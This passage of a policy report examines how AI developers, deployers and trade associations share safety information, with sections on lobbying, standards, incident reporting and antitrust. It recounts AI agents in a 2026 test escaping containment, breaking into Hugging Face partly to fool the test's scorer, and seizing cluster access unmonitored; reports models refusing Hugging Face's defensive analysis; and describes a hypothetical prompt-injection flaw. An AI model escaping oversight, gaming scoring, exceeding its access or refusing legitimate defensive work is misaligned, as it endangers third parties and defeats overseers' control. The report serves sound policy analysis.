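ACT | The App Association, based in Washington, describes itself as a global trade association for small technology companies. More than half of its estimated $9 million in sponsorship revenue in 2020 came from Apple, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by Gizmodo. Former employees told Bloomberg the real share was much higher. Bloomberg also found that ACT's lobbying closely followed Apple's, even when Apple's interests conflicted with those of app developers (Apple World Today's *App Association gets most of its funding from Apple*).

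ACT confirmed that Apple supplies more than half of its funding, but denied being beholden to the company and pointed out that Apple is a sponsor, not a member. Apple therefore has no vote, but funding on that scale gives it influence without one.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) and LobbyControl, a German watchdog, filed a complaint that ACT's entry in the EU's lobbying register was misleading. They objected that ACT had sided with Apple in several antitrust cases and over the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits the power of large platforms. App developers, whom ACT supposedly serves, depend on Apple's store and pay its commission, so their interests in these disputes were directly opposed to those of Apple, ACT's sponsor.

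On AI, ACT's requests look closer to what small firms need. ACT | The App Association (2024) commented on a proposed US rule that would have made developers of the most advanced models report to the Commerce Department. It argued that large developers often pass compliance burdens on to the small firms that use their models. It also feared that a loosely worded rule would force every American company to report each quarter that it had trained no such model.

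An appendix to the comments proposes duties for each kind of company. Developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on, should look for safety problems, document what they did about them and explain the model's limits to the companies that use it, which is information the clinic-software firm could use. ACT also wants whoever can best reduce a risk to be responsible for doing so. That principle does not settle the hardest disputes, since a developer and a deployer can each argue that the other was better placed to catch a missing dosage.

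Companies can also get around voting rules by sponsoring associations. ETSI allows a corporate group only one vote, but an association the group sponsors is not one of its subsidiaries. ip fray's *Apple/Google/Amazon lobbying front takes astroturfing to new level of deception*, a blog post hostile to ACT, reported in 2025 that ACT had applied to join ETSI. If associations had to declare any funder that provides more than, say, a tenth of their income, ETSI's other members could at least judge such an application.

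Large companies can be heard more than once in a simpler way, by joining many organisations. Apple belongs to all but one of the 15 biggest technology think tanks that lobby the EU, according to a watchdog's analysis reported by 9to5Mac. An official who gets similar letters from several of them may overestimate how many companies agree. In *Uncovering Big Tech Lobbying*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance complains of a related problem, citing data that over 20% of participants in European Commission workshops on technology rules did not disclose their industry ties.

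Small-firm associations also hold places alongside the confederation they belong to. The European AI Forum and three of its member associations all have places on the AI Act's advisory forum. Several places may only partly offset the disadvantage of firms that could never send anyone themselves, but officials still need to know that the four organisations are connected.

### National delegations and the AI Act's standards

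Firms also have a say in Europe's technical standards for AI through national delegations. The AI Act sets broad requirements and leaves much of the detail to these standards. Authorities presume that a product which follows a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers, so a small firm may rely on the standard more than on any position paper.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write most of the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. Its members are national standards bodies. Each runs a "mirror" committee where companies, researchers and others discuss the drafts and decide what their country's delegation will support. The national bodies vote on the finished standard, and larger countries' votes count for more.

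Voting in JTC 21 also has two levels, with a mirror committee in each country deciding the national vote. A committee that splits 11 to 9 sends the same vote as a unanimous one, so a concern that small deployers share across Europe can lose narrowly in one country after another and never reach JTC 21. Nationally nominated experts also work on the drafts, which gives an advantage to companies that can spare people at both levels. At $800 a day, half a day a week in a mirror committee and another half-day in a European drafting group would cost a firm $41,600 a year.

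Small Business Standards, which the DIGITAL SME Alliance helped to found, bypasses the national delegations by sending experts directly to European committees to represent small firms. These experts have no vote, but they can comment on drafts and raise objections that every delegation has dropped. One expert may have to represent a clinic-software firm, a machine builder and a recruitment start-up in the same meeting.

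The standards are late, which Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, gives as one reason the Act has not taken effect on time. MLex's *AI Act's enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says* reports the alliance's finding that most were still drafts. The European AI Forum argued that companies need at least 12 months to put a finished standard into practice. A large company can shorten this by having its own experts follow the drafts, but a small firm may not see the text until it is finished, and can only start then.

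### Ten American associations and one letter

American associations often act together without forming a confederation, by agreeing on a letter for one occasion. Any association that dislikes the letter can decline to sign. On 14 May 2026, for example, ten American associations wrote to the federal government about AI and cyber attacks (American Fintech Council, *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026).

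The ten signatories included the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), the Healthcare Leadership Council, the Business Software Alliance and TechNet, a technology association. ICBA's *Leading American Trade Associations Urge Federal Action to Address AI-Enabled Cyber Risk* (2026) also lists energy among the sectors represented, but no association of power companies signed. The signatory closest to that sector is the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, whose members make electrical equipment.

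In their letter, the associations start from the premise that AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them. They cite tests in which frontier models did a year's worth of manual security testing in weeks. They make 12 recommendations, including a national risk assessment, more investment in the public catalogue of software flaws and fewer overlapping rules on reporting cyber incidents.

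The associations discuss coordination with AI developers in the introduction and the last recommendation. They ask the government to encourage frontier developers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to voluntarily test advanced models together and share what they learn. They praise Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of collaboration and offer their own expertise, but they make no direct requests of developers.

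Community banks had some protection against being overlooked in this letter, because American banks have separate associations by size and ICBA could have refused to sign. ICBA represents community banks, while the Bank Policy Institute mainly represents larger ones, according to American Banker's *Banks push Congress to renew cyber threat sharing protections*. Still, the recommendation on testing reserves no places for small operators, and a community bank would struggle to staff a joint test with a frontier developer.

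Frontier developers were more specific about their own duties in an open letter that summer. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others said frontier companies should give defenders access to their most capable models during major cyber incidents, along with "significant funding, training, and hands-on support". The letter called for particular help for critical infrastructure providers. The ten associations had not asked developers for any of this in May, although they represent many of the likely recipients. Because their members are so different, and some of them also represent frontier developers, the associations may have found it easier to agree on what the government should do than on what to demand from those companies.

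## How safety information passes between developers and deployers

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, agreed to exchange safety warnings through a private channel. Deployers have no comparable channel to developers. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, caught an AI agent inside its systems and took about a week to learn that it was OpenAI's. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have offered help during major cyber incidents, but a hospital can use that help only if it knows whom to ask and the developers know what has happened.

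### What the forum's members share

All six members signed the agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* of 28 March 2025. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what it should cover. Sharing is voluntary and falls into three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
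- Threats are attempts to get at a model without permission or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers might be and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks.

The forum has not published its procedure for sharing reports, but some early trials show roughly how it works. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people who misuse its models, the forum arranged for researchers at the other companies to hear the main lessons. Under the agreement, a member can send such details confidentially so that the others can check whether their own models have the same flaw.

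Recipients may use shared safety information only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. These include improving safeguards, testing models, detecting attacks and repairing the recipient's own systems. A company therefore can't use a rival's flaw in a sales pitch, which makes the rival more willing to report it.

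According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, its members had exchanged jailbreak collections, safety protocols and information about security flaws by February 2026. The forum had also used this material to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that might come from a researcher or an attacker. In the May brief, the forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

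Those are the forum's own descriptions, and they are hard to check because it has not disclosed how many reports members have sent, how many came from each company, how long fixes took or which flaws they addressed. An outsider can't tell whether the six companies share jailbreaks daily or every few months. Details of an unfixed flaw should stay secret, but publishing an annual count of reports and the typical time to a fix would barely help attackers.

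The forum describes sharing among its members as a first step. It plans to try the arrangement with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, and to explore sharing with governments. It also wants to distribute safety tools more widely, the part of the plan most likely to reach deployers.

### A warning that starts with a developer

Suppose Anthropic's researchers find that instructions hidden in an uploaded letter can make Fable 5.2 reveal text from other documents it has open. They report the flaw through the forum. Google and OpenAI test their own models for the same weakness, and Amazon can adjust its filters on Bedrock.

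The 20-person clinic-software firm hears nothing from the forum, although its clinics upload letters from strangers every day. This does no harm if Anthropic can fix the model within hours. But the firm may have to do part of the fix itself, for example by processing each patient's letters separately. It would also want to search its logs for past leaks, because it might have to tell its clinics about them.

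Anthropic is free to warn customers about a flaw in its own model, but this firm buys the model from Amazon. The nine permitted uses mostly concern a recipient's own models, systems and research, and do not include warning customers. Amazon would probably want Anthropic's permission before passing the details on. The warning can therefore reach Amazon without reaching the firm that needs it, even though everyone has followed the rules.

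Developers outside the forum can miss warnings too. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others with small changes, so a deployer that rents a model from Cohere or Mistral may remain exposed to an attack that the six members have already blocked. The forum plans to admit other frontier companies, which would close this gap even if no deployers joined.

### A report that starts with a deployer

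The same firm found 14 summaries with a missing dosage in one month. If it produces 20,000 summaries a month and normally finds ten such errors, and the errors are independent, chance alone would produce 14 or more in about one month out of seven. The firm therefore can't be sure that a recent update made the model worse, and a busy support team has some reason to ignore the complaint.

If 50 similar firms pooled their error counts, they would expect 500 errors and find 700. Chance would almost never produce a rise that large, so the developer would know it had a real fault to look for. No single firm has this evidence, and the developer doesn't either, because it can't read its customers' logs.

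The firm cannot send its report through the forum because it isn't a member and could not meet the admission criteria. The subject is also a poor fit. A missing dosage does affect a model's "intended functionality", which the first category mentions, but the forum's examples are all attacks on models, and the agreement is meant to address dangers to national security and public safety.

Other bodies would not accept the report either. CoSAI does not cover hallucinations, and SAFE would admit deployers but is meant for reports of break-ins and leaks.

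The forum's May brief distinguishes formal incident reports, which a company sends to an authority after a serious event, from the voluntary exchange of early warnings. It argues that near misses and minor failures belong in voluntary channels, because a legal duty to report everything would make the serious cases hard to spot. That division is sensible, but the forum's own voluntary channel excludes deployers, who see many of the minor failures first.

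### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. The models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, partly to find out how to fool the test's automatic scorer. The table draws on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The 17 July entry comes from OpenAI's technical report, as quoted in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

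| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and the internet. The significance does not reach the people who later lead the security response. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. Its monitoring detects them, and its staff contain the intrusion and inform law enforcement. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing whose model was responsible. |
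| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity, and staff begin to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and notifies Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

The victim detected the intrusion about a week before the developer, OpenAI, knew that it was responsible. The two companies were in touch on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim itself, and they had no routine for comparing evidence.

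With such a routine, Hugging Face could have sent technical traces of the intruder to every frontier developer, and each could have searched its records for a match. OpenAI might still have missed the match, because its agents sent some of their traffic through other companies' services. An early match would also have helped OpenAI, because the agents kept working after Hugging Face had shut them out, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

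Better monitoring would have helped more than any channel between companies. OpenAI had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had a channel for sharing safety information, or the beginnings of one, that did not include the other. OpenAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and could have warned the other five members under the agreement, since the third category covers both cyber attacks and models that act on their own. Hugging Face was not a member. Its staff later helped draft SAFE, but OpenAI had not joined the alliance behind SAFE by early August.

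The agents had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI first published its statement on the incident on 21 July, and in later updates it promised to notify the services' owners directly (OpenAI, 2026). The owners depended on OpenAI's investigation to learn what had happened, as did other users of the software through which the agents had first reached the internet. OpenAI reported the flaws in that software to its maker, as finders of security flaws ordinarily do when they know whom to tell.

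Hugging Face also lacked a way to get emergency help. Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable refused to do much of its analysis, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face ran an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead, which also kept stolen passwords on Hugging Face's own machines. OpenAI has a programme that gives approved defenders access with fewer restrictions, and it admitted Hugging Face after the attack. A hospital that has to apply for such a programme during an intrusion will probably be admitted too late.

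Hugging Face had the skills to detect the agents and the computers to run a large model of its own. A firm of 20 people might not have noticed the agents until OpenAI called.

### Voluntary sharing or a duty to report

OpenAI and other companies later disclosed more escapes by AI agents, often weeks or months after they happened, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. In some cases, independent researchers found the escape first. This is evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure alone. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) makes the legal case for stronger requirements.

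Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require AI firms to disclose cyber attacks by agents. The disclosures would include what engineers asked an agent to do and each step it took, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*. Investigators need those records to tell a deliberate attack from a test that went wrong. But the records may contain passwords, customers' data and working methods of attack, so it would be safer to give them to investigators than to publish them.

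The forum worries that a duty to report could discourage companies from sharing information voluntarily. If telling its peers about a near miss means a company must also tell a regulator, its lawyers will advise it to say less. Legislators can reduce this problem by limiting how a regulator may use a voluntary report against the company that sent it.

On 10 November the Australian government announced plans to make frontier developers report incidents rapidly, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website and ministers judged the disclosure inadequate. A parliamentary committee had recommended wider protection for companies that come forward. The government has agreed to explore the idea, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement did not mention it. The planned duty falls on frontier developers, so deployers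 would still need another way to report what they see.

### How banks share warnings

Banks handle a similar problem through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which was founded in 1999, a year after a US presidential directive encouraged critical industries to form such centres. When a bank finds a new fraud or malicious program, it sends a report to the centre. The centre can remove the bank's name before warning other members, so the bank can report an attack without alarming its customers.

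Each warning carries a marking that tells recipients how far it may travel. The centre uses the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains:

- Red information is only for the individuals who receive it.
- Amber information may go to colleagues and clients who need it. A stricter version keeps it inside the recipient's organisation.
- Green information may go to the wider professional community, but not to the public.
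- Clear information may go to anyone.

An amber marking would solve the problem with the hidden instructions in Fable 5.2. Amazon could pass the warning to the clinic-software firm, and the firm could tell its clinics, without negotiating permission at the time. The sender can also mark the working attack red and the advice on blocking it green.

FS-ISAC charges banks by size. In the mid-2010s, the smallest paid about $250 a year and the largest about $50,000. Higher tiers included more user accounts and services, and a bank that wanted only urgent alerts could get them for free. If a day of staff time costs $800, the $250 fee equals less than a third of a day's work. A small bank still needs someone to read the warnings, but that person doesn't have to attend meetings or argue over drafts.

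Large banks have reason to accept this arrangement even though small banks contribute less. A thief who succeeds at one bank will try the same method at the next, and banks are connected through the payment system. The legal risk is also fairly low, because US competition authorities stated in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if it is properly designed.

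AI deployers have less in common than banks do. A clinic-software firm and a recruitment start-up may use the same model but have nothing else in common, and only the developer can fix the model. An information-sharing centre for deployers would therefore need developers to join and respond to reports. Existing centres also deal mainly with attacks, so their staff may not know what to do when a model leaves out a dosage.

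Not every centre starts with small firms in mind. McCann (2026) reports in *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative* that eight large American communications companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Comcast, founded their own centre in May 2026. Eight companies can build trust quickly, but a small internet provider will benefit only if they let it join or pass on their warnings.

### Plans for an AI centre

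The Trump administration proposed an information-sharing centre for AI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the IT industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, welcomed the interest but argued for using existing centres. In October, a private organisation called AI-ISAC launched at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida (EIN Presswire, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, 2025). It is separate from the federal plan, so a company can't tell from the name alone which body it would be joining.

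The federal centre was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" in February 2026. Nick Andersen of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

In July, the government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can send it reports of software flaws that AI models have found. Its staff check that each flaw is real, remove duplicates and send the details to whoever can write or install a patch. Taking part is voluntary, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists liability and confidentiality among the points companies should consider before joining.

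Gold Eagle deals with flaws that models find in other software. It could warn the clinic-software firm about a security flaw in its database, but it isn't designed to tell Anthropic that Fable 5.2 drops dosages. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House declined to name the participating companies. A small firm therefore cannot easily find out whether its suppliers take part.

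In the autumn, a White House task force that did not include CISA began working on AI incident reporting. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that CISA's absence could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators. On 12 November, task force members discussed national standards for developers' incident reports and ways to let operators report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December, and without it a small company might not send any warnings.

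Some proposals for a centre leave deployers out. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend one under the Department of Homeland Security to connect frontier developers with national security agencies. They are mainly concerned with enemies who secretly tamper with a model, and a small, trusted group makes sense for dealing with that threat. Such a group would not help developers learn about ordinary failures.

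Meserole, the forum's director, prefers to build on existing channels, which could work for the clinic-software firm. A centre for the health sector could combine reports from many small suppliers, remove patients' details and send the developer one well-documented complaint. Each developer would then deal with perhaps a couple of dozen centres instead of thousands of firms.

In September the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and an existing information-sharing centre to help state and local governments defend themselves with AI. The pilot does not cover reporting faults in the models, but it is a modest start because it gives a centre with many small members a working relationship with a frontier developer.

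### Shared tools and mentoring for small platforms

A safety warning is of little use to a firm that has no staff to act on it. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, gives small platforms information they can use largely automatically.

When a member removes a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash, a string of characters that identifies the file, to a shared database. Other platforms calculate the hashes of new uploads and look for matches. The platforms don't have to exchange the video itself, and a small platform doesn't need a specialist to recognise it. The database held more than 200,000 distinct hashes in 2019 and more than 300,000 a year later.

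In the first 24 hours after the March 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video. Users had edited many of them to avoid detection. Facebook shared the hashes of more than 800 visibly different versions, which a platform with a handful of moderators could not have collected by itself.

GIFCT also supports mentoring by Tech Against Terrorism, an initiative that began with United Nations backing. Its staff help small platforms write rules on terrorist content, handle complaints and publish data on what they remove. By 2019 the two groups' joint workshops had reached more than 100 technology companies. The mentoring prepares platforms to meet GIFCT's membership requirements, so a small company that doesn't qualify at first can work towards joining.

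Developers could offer deployers similar tools, such as a filter that recognises known attacks in uploaded documents. They could also supply a set of test cases to run whenever a model changes. The clinic-software firm could add its 14 bad summaries to those tests, with the patients' details removed, and every other user of the model would then check for the same fault.

Matching works less well for language than for video, because an attacker can reword a jailbreak in seconds, while a copied video still has to look like the original. Mistakes can also spread through a shared tool. If one GIFCT member adds a news report to the database by mistake, other platforms may delete the report too, and the smallest platforms are the least able to check. Similarly, a shared filter that blocks text about overdoses would stop a clinic from summarising a poisoned patient's notes.

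### Leaks, misuse and tiered release

Wider sharing makes leaks more likely. If each company that receives a working jailbreak has a 1% chance of leaking it before the developer can fix the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six recipients and 70% with 120. The chance that all 120 keep the secret is 0.99^120, or about 30%.

Suppose that anything sent to all 120 deployers has a 70% chance of leaking, that a leaked jailbreak would cause $10 million of harm, and that an early warning would save each deployer $20,000. Sharing the jailbreak with all of them would save $2.4 million but cause an expected $7 million of harm. It would be better to tell them only which feature to switch off. If that warning leaked, attackers would learn which feature is vulnerable but not how to exploit it, which might cause $500,000 of harm, or an expected $350,000. Even if the shorter warning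 were only half as useful, it would save deployers $1.2 million.

When attackers already know how to exploit a flaw, a leaked warning adds little harm, while every deployer who hasn't been warned remains exposed. Developers should therefore warn more people, and sooner, once they see a flaw being exploited. Hugging Face published a general account of an intrusion into its systems within days, after it had closed the attackers' way in.

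Recipients can also misuse information without leaking it. A company might use a rival's report to win customers, or a criminal might register a small firm to receive early warnings. A centre has to check who its members are, and checking a firm of 20 people costs about as much as checking a bank. Associations that already know their members could do some of this checking.

Tiered release is a compromise that gives different groups different amounts of detail at different times. For the hidden-instruction flaw, the developers could receive the working attack at once, and sector centres could receive a technical description the same day. Deployers would get a plain instruction, such as to stop processing several patients' letters together. Everyone else would get the full account after the flaw was repaired.

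Gold reports that some developers have begun holding back their most capable models so that selected partners can first use them to find and patch flaws in the partners' own software. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government was to set up a system for reviewing advanced models up to 30 days before developers give them to other "trusted partners" and, after that, to the public.

The delay gives defenders time they would not have if attackers got the model on the same day. But it helps only the defenders chosen for early access, who are likely to be companies that developers already know. A water company with two IT staff may not get early access and could not do much with it if it did.

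Developers could reserve some early-access places for sector centres, whose engineers would test software that many small operators use and send those operators the patches. This wouldn't remove the head start that start-up founders complain about, but developers could reduce it by allowing early access only for security work, much as the forum limits the use of shared reports, and by announcing in advance when each stage will end.

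## What competition law allows competitors to agree

Competition law limits what competitors may agree, and it applies when AI developers share jailbreaks or settle on a common test. It also gives a small firm some protection when larger companies shut it out of an industry body it needs.

### Agreements condemned outright and agreements weighed

In the United States, the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. It also applies only to agreements. A developer that decides by itself to delay a model for six months doesn't violate section 1, but two developers that promise each other the same delay might. Rivals sometimes behave alike because they watch each other, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007)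 the Supreme Court held that alleging parallel behaviour alone is not enough for a lawsuit to proceed.

Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal outright, or "per se", because such agreements nearly always harm customers. A good motive is no defence. Felstead gives two examples from AI that sound almost reasonable. Two developers might agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that they can keep paying for safety research. Or one might take business customers and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work. Both agreements would probably be illegal, and the first would raise costs for the 20-person firm that sells software to clinics.

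Other terms of sale can count as prices. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers had agreed to stop giving shops interest-free credit, and the Supreme Court held that the agreement was illegal in itself. Developers that jointly refused to accept liability for their models' mistakes would run a similar risk, though each could still refuse separately.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm against benefit. Suppose Anthropic and Google test their unreleased models together. A plaintiff would first have to show that this harms competition, perhaps because each company learns what the other is about to sell. The companies could answer that joint testing finds flaws and gives customers better models. The plaintiff could still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have had the same benefit, such as hiring an independent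 tester who kept each company's plans secret from the other.

The benefit of an agreement has to be one that competition law recognises. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding because they feared that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected any defence "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Developers can still argue that joint testing improves their models, but they will find it much harder to defend an agreed slowdown, because the main argument for one is that competition between them is too dangerous for the public.

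The Department of Justice (DOJ), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state governments and private plaintiffs can all sue. Private plaintiffs bring most cases and can recover three times their losses. Even if the government promises not to sue a company, its customers still can.

### Safety work from least to most risky

The table sorts the main kinds of joint safety work by their legal risk in the United States.

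| Activity | Likely treatment | What makes it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing flaws and attacks | Usually lawful | Adding prices, release dates or customer plans |
| Joint testing | Weighed, and probably lawful | Revealing what a rival's next product can do |
| Common safety standards | Weighed, with attention to how members wrote them | Closed drafting, compulsory use or packed votes |
| Agreed release dates | Close to a restriction of output | A promise to wait for each other |
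| Agreed slowdown | Possibly condemned outright | Limits on training or capabilities |

A single conversation can fall under more than one row. If Anthropic tells Google how hidden instructions trick Fable 5.2, it is sharing a flaw. If it adds that the repair will delay its next model until March, Google could use that to plan its own release. Lawyers therefore often attend such meetings and keep them to an agreed agenda, which adds to the cost for a small firm that wants to host or join one.

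Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing, incident sharing and joint development of test models. Standards need more care, because members can use them to exclude a rival or agree to do very little. In 1969 the DOJ accused the largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The companies had a joint programme to develop those controls, and they settled without admitting the charge. A cooperative safety programme can slow safety work if no member fears that a competitor will do better.

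For slowdowns, the details of the arrangement matter a great deal. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until somebody has investigated and put safeguards in place. They described four versions, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each:

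- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little risk, because there is no agreement.
- Developers sign a contract to pause when one of them fails. A court could well treat this as an agreement to restrict output and condemn it outright.
- Each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor and promises to stop when the auditor reports a failure anywhere. One company's failure still stops another's work, but objective tests and an independent auditor might persuade a court to weigh the benefits.
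- A law requires the pause. Developers that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that wording also matters, and that a court would view companies that invest together in safety research and set their own timetables more favorably than companies that agree to slow down together. The advice is sound but limited, because a plaintiff would still ask whether the timetables were really independent.

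### Four cases about excluding competitors

The Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared news only with each other. A newspaper that competed with no member could join fairly easily, but one that competed with a member had to pay a large sum and win a majority vote if that member objected. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that these by-laws broke the Sherman Act. The cooperative did not have to admit everyone, but it could no longer disadvantage applicants for competing with a member.

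An AI industry body can therefore ask applicants about their expertise or security. It should not let members veto their competitors or charge those competitors more. The Frontier Model Forum's published membership criteria carry less legal risk than a veto or higher fees would. If Cohere met all of the criteria and the members rejected it because it sells a rival model, the forum would have a weak legal defence.

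This case helps the clinic-software firm less, because the forum can exclude it for not training models. But some of the forum's members also compete with deployers. Microsoft, for example, sells software that drafts clinical notes. If Microsoft used the forum's warnings to protect that product, and the makers of rival products couldn't get them, those makers would have an argument much like the excluded newspapers'.

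*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) shows the limits of that argument. About 100 office-supply shops owned a buying cooperative and expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal, even without a hearing. It said that such a cooperative needs rules, and that a court should weigh the effects of an expulsion unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that firms need in order to compete.

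A body therefore needs stronger grounds for excluding firms as they come to depend on it. The AI Alliance's association could probably expel a start-up for not paying its dues with little legal risk, because the start-up can sell its product without being a member. If hospitals bought only from firms certified by a particular body, that body would need better reasons to refuse certification. The planned Standards Authority could reach that position if its certificates become widely used. Even where the law doesn't require them, written reasons and an appeal would help a body show that it had not excluded a firm simply to protect its members.

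*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its main competitor was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman arranged for the society to receive a question about such devices, and the chairman drafted a reply suggesting that Hydrolevel's was unsafe. The competitor's sales staff showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though the society had gained nothing from it.

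Many AI bodies also rely on experts lent by their members. Suppose an engineer from a developer of closed models chairs a testing committee and answers an enquiry on the body's letterhead by saying that models with open weights cannot meet the body's standard. Under *Hydrolevel*, the body could be liable if the reply was meant to harm a competitor. It can protect itself by keeping members out of rulings on their rivals, having a second person check every official interpretation, and publishing the question and the answer. These precautions also help small firms, which might otherwise learn of such a ruling only when a customer cancels.

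The last case, *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), is about packed meetings. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American governments adopt as law. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, learned that the association was about to approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join and vote against it at the 1980 annual meeting, and plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. Assuming all the recruits voted as instructed, plastic would have won by 390 to 164 without them. The Supreme Court let a jury verdict against a steel conduit maker stand, because a private association is not a legislature and its members had an economic interest in the result.

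A one-member, one-vote rule is open to the same trick. If CoSAI's board had 40 members, a member that paid for 13 tiny firms to join would control 14 of 53 votes, or 26%, just enough to block any specification. At CoSAI's lowest dues, this would cost $33,800 a year, less than half the price of one premier membership. A body can make this harder by asking who pays each member's dues, or by making new members wait before they vote, whereas the steel makers' recruits could vote almost at once.

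These rulings are more useful to a small firm in an argument than in court. An antitrust case can take years and cost millions of dollars, so a firm of 20 people would need its association, a state attorney general or a lawyer working for a share of the damages to bring one. An industry body's lawyers know the cases, so a short letter citing *Associated Press* may get a faster answer than a complaint about fairness.

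### Asking government for rules together

Competitors have much more freedom when they ask the government to act. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had campaigned for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, and the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply. The Court extended this protection to lobbying executive officials in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). The protection applies even if the petitioners want to harm their competitors. The main exception is for shams, such as a series of baseless objections filed only to delay a rival.

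A trade association's letter to Congress is therefore safe from antitrust law even when it is entirely self-interested. Deployers could jointly ask for a law that makes developers answer error reports within ten working days, and developers could jointly oppose it. But antitrust law still applies to what the petitioners do in the meantime. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants had refused new cases until the city raised their pay. They wanted a change in the law, and their clients might have benefited from better-paid lawyers, but the Supreme Court condemned the boycott outright.

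Developers may likewise ask Congress to order a pause, but they may not agree to begin one while they wait. The 50 deployers that want answers within ten days may not jointly threaten a developer with a boycott lasting until Congress acts. They could probably publish a model contract with a ten-day clause, provided each remained free to sign different terms.

### Guidance withdrawn and guidance under review

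In 2000, the DOJ and FTC issued general guidelines on how they would judge collaborations between competitors. The guidelines included two safety zones, within which the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone. One covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of each affected market. The other covered joint research if at least three other independent groups could carry out similar work. Neither zone covered agreements that courts condemn outright.

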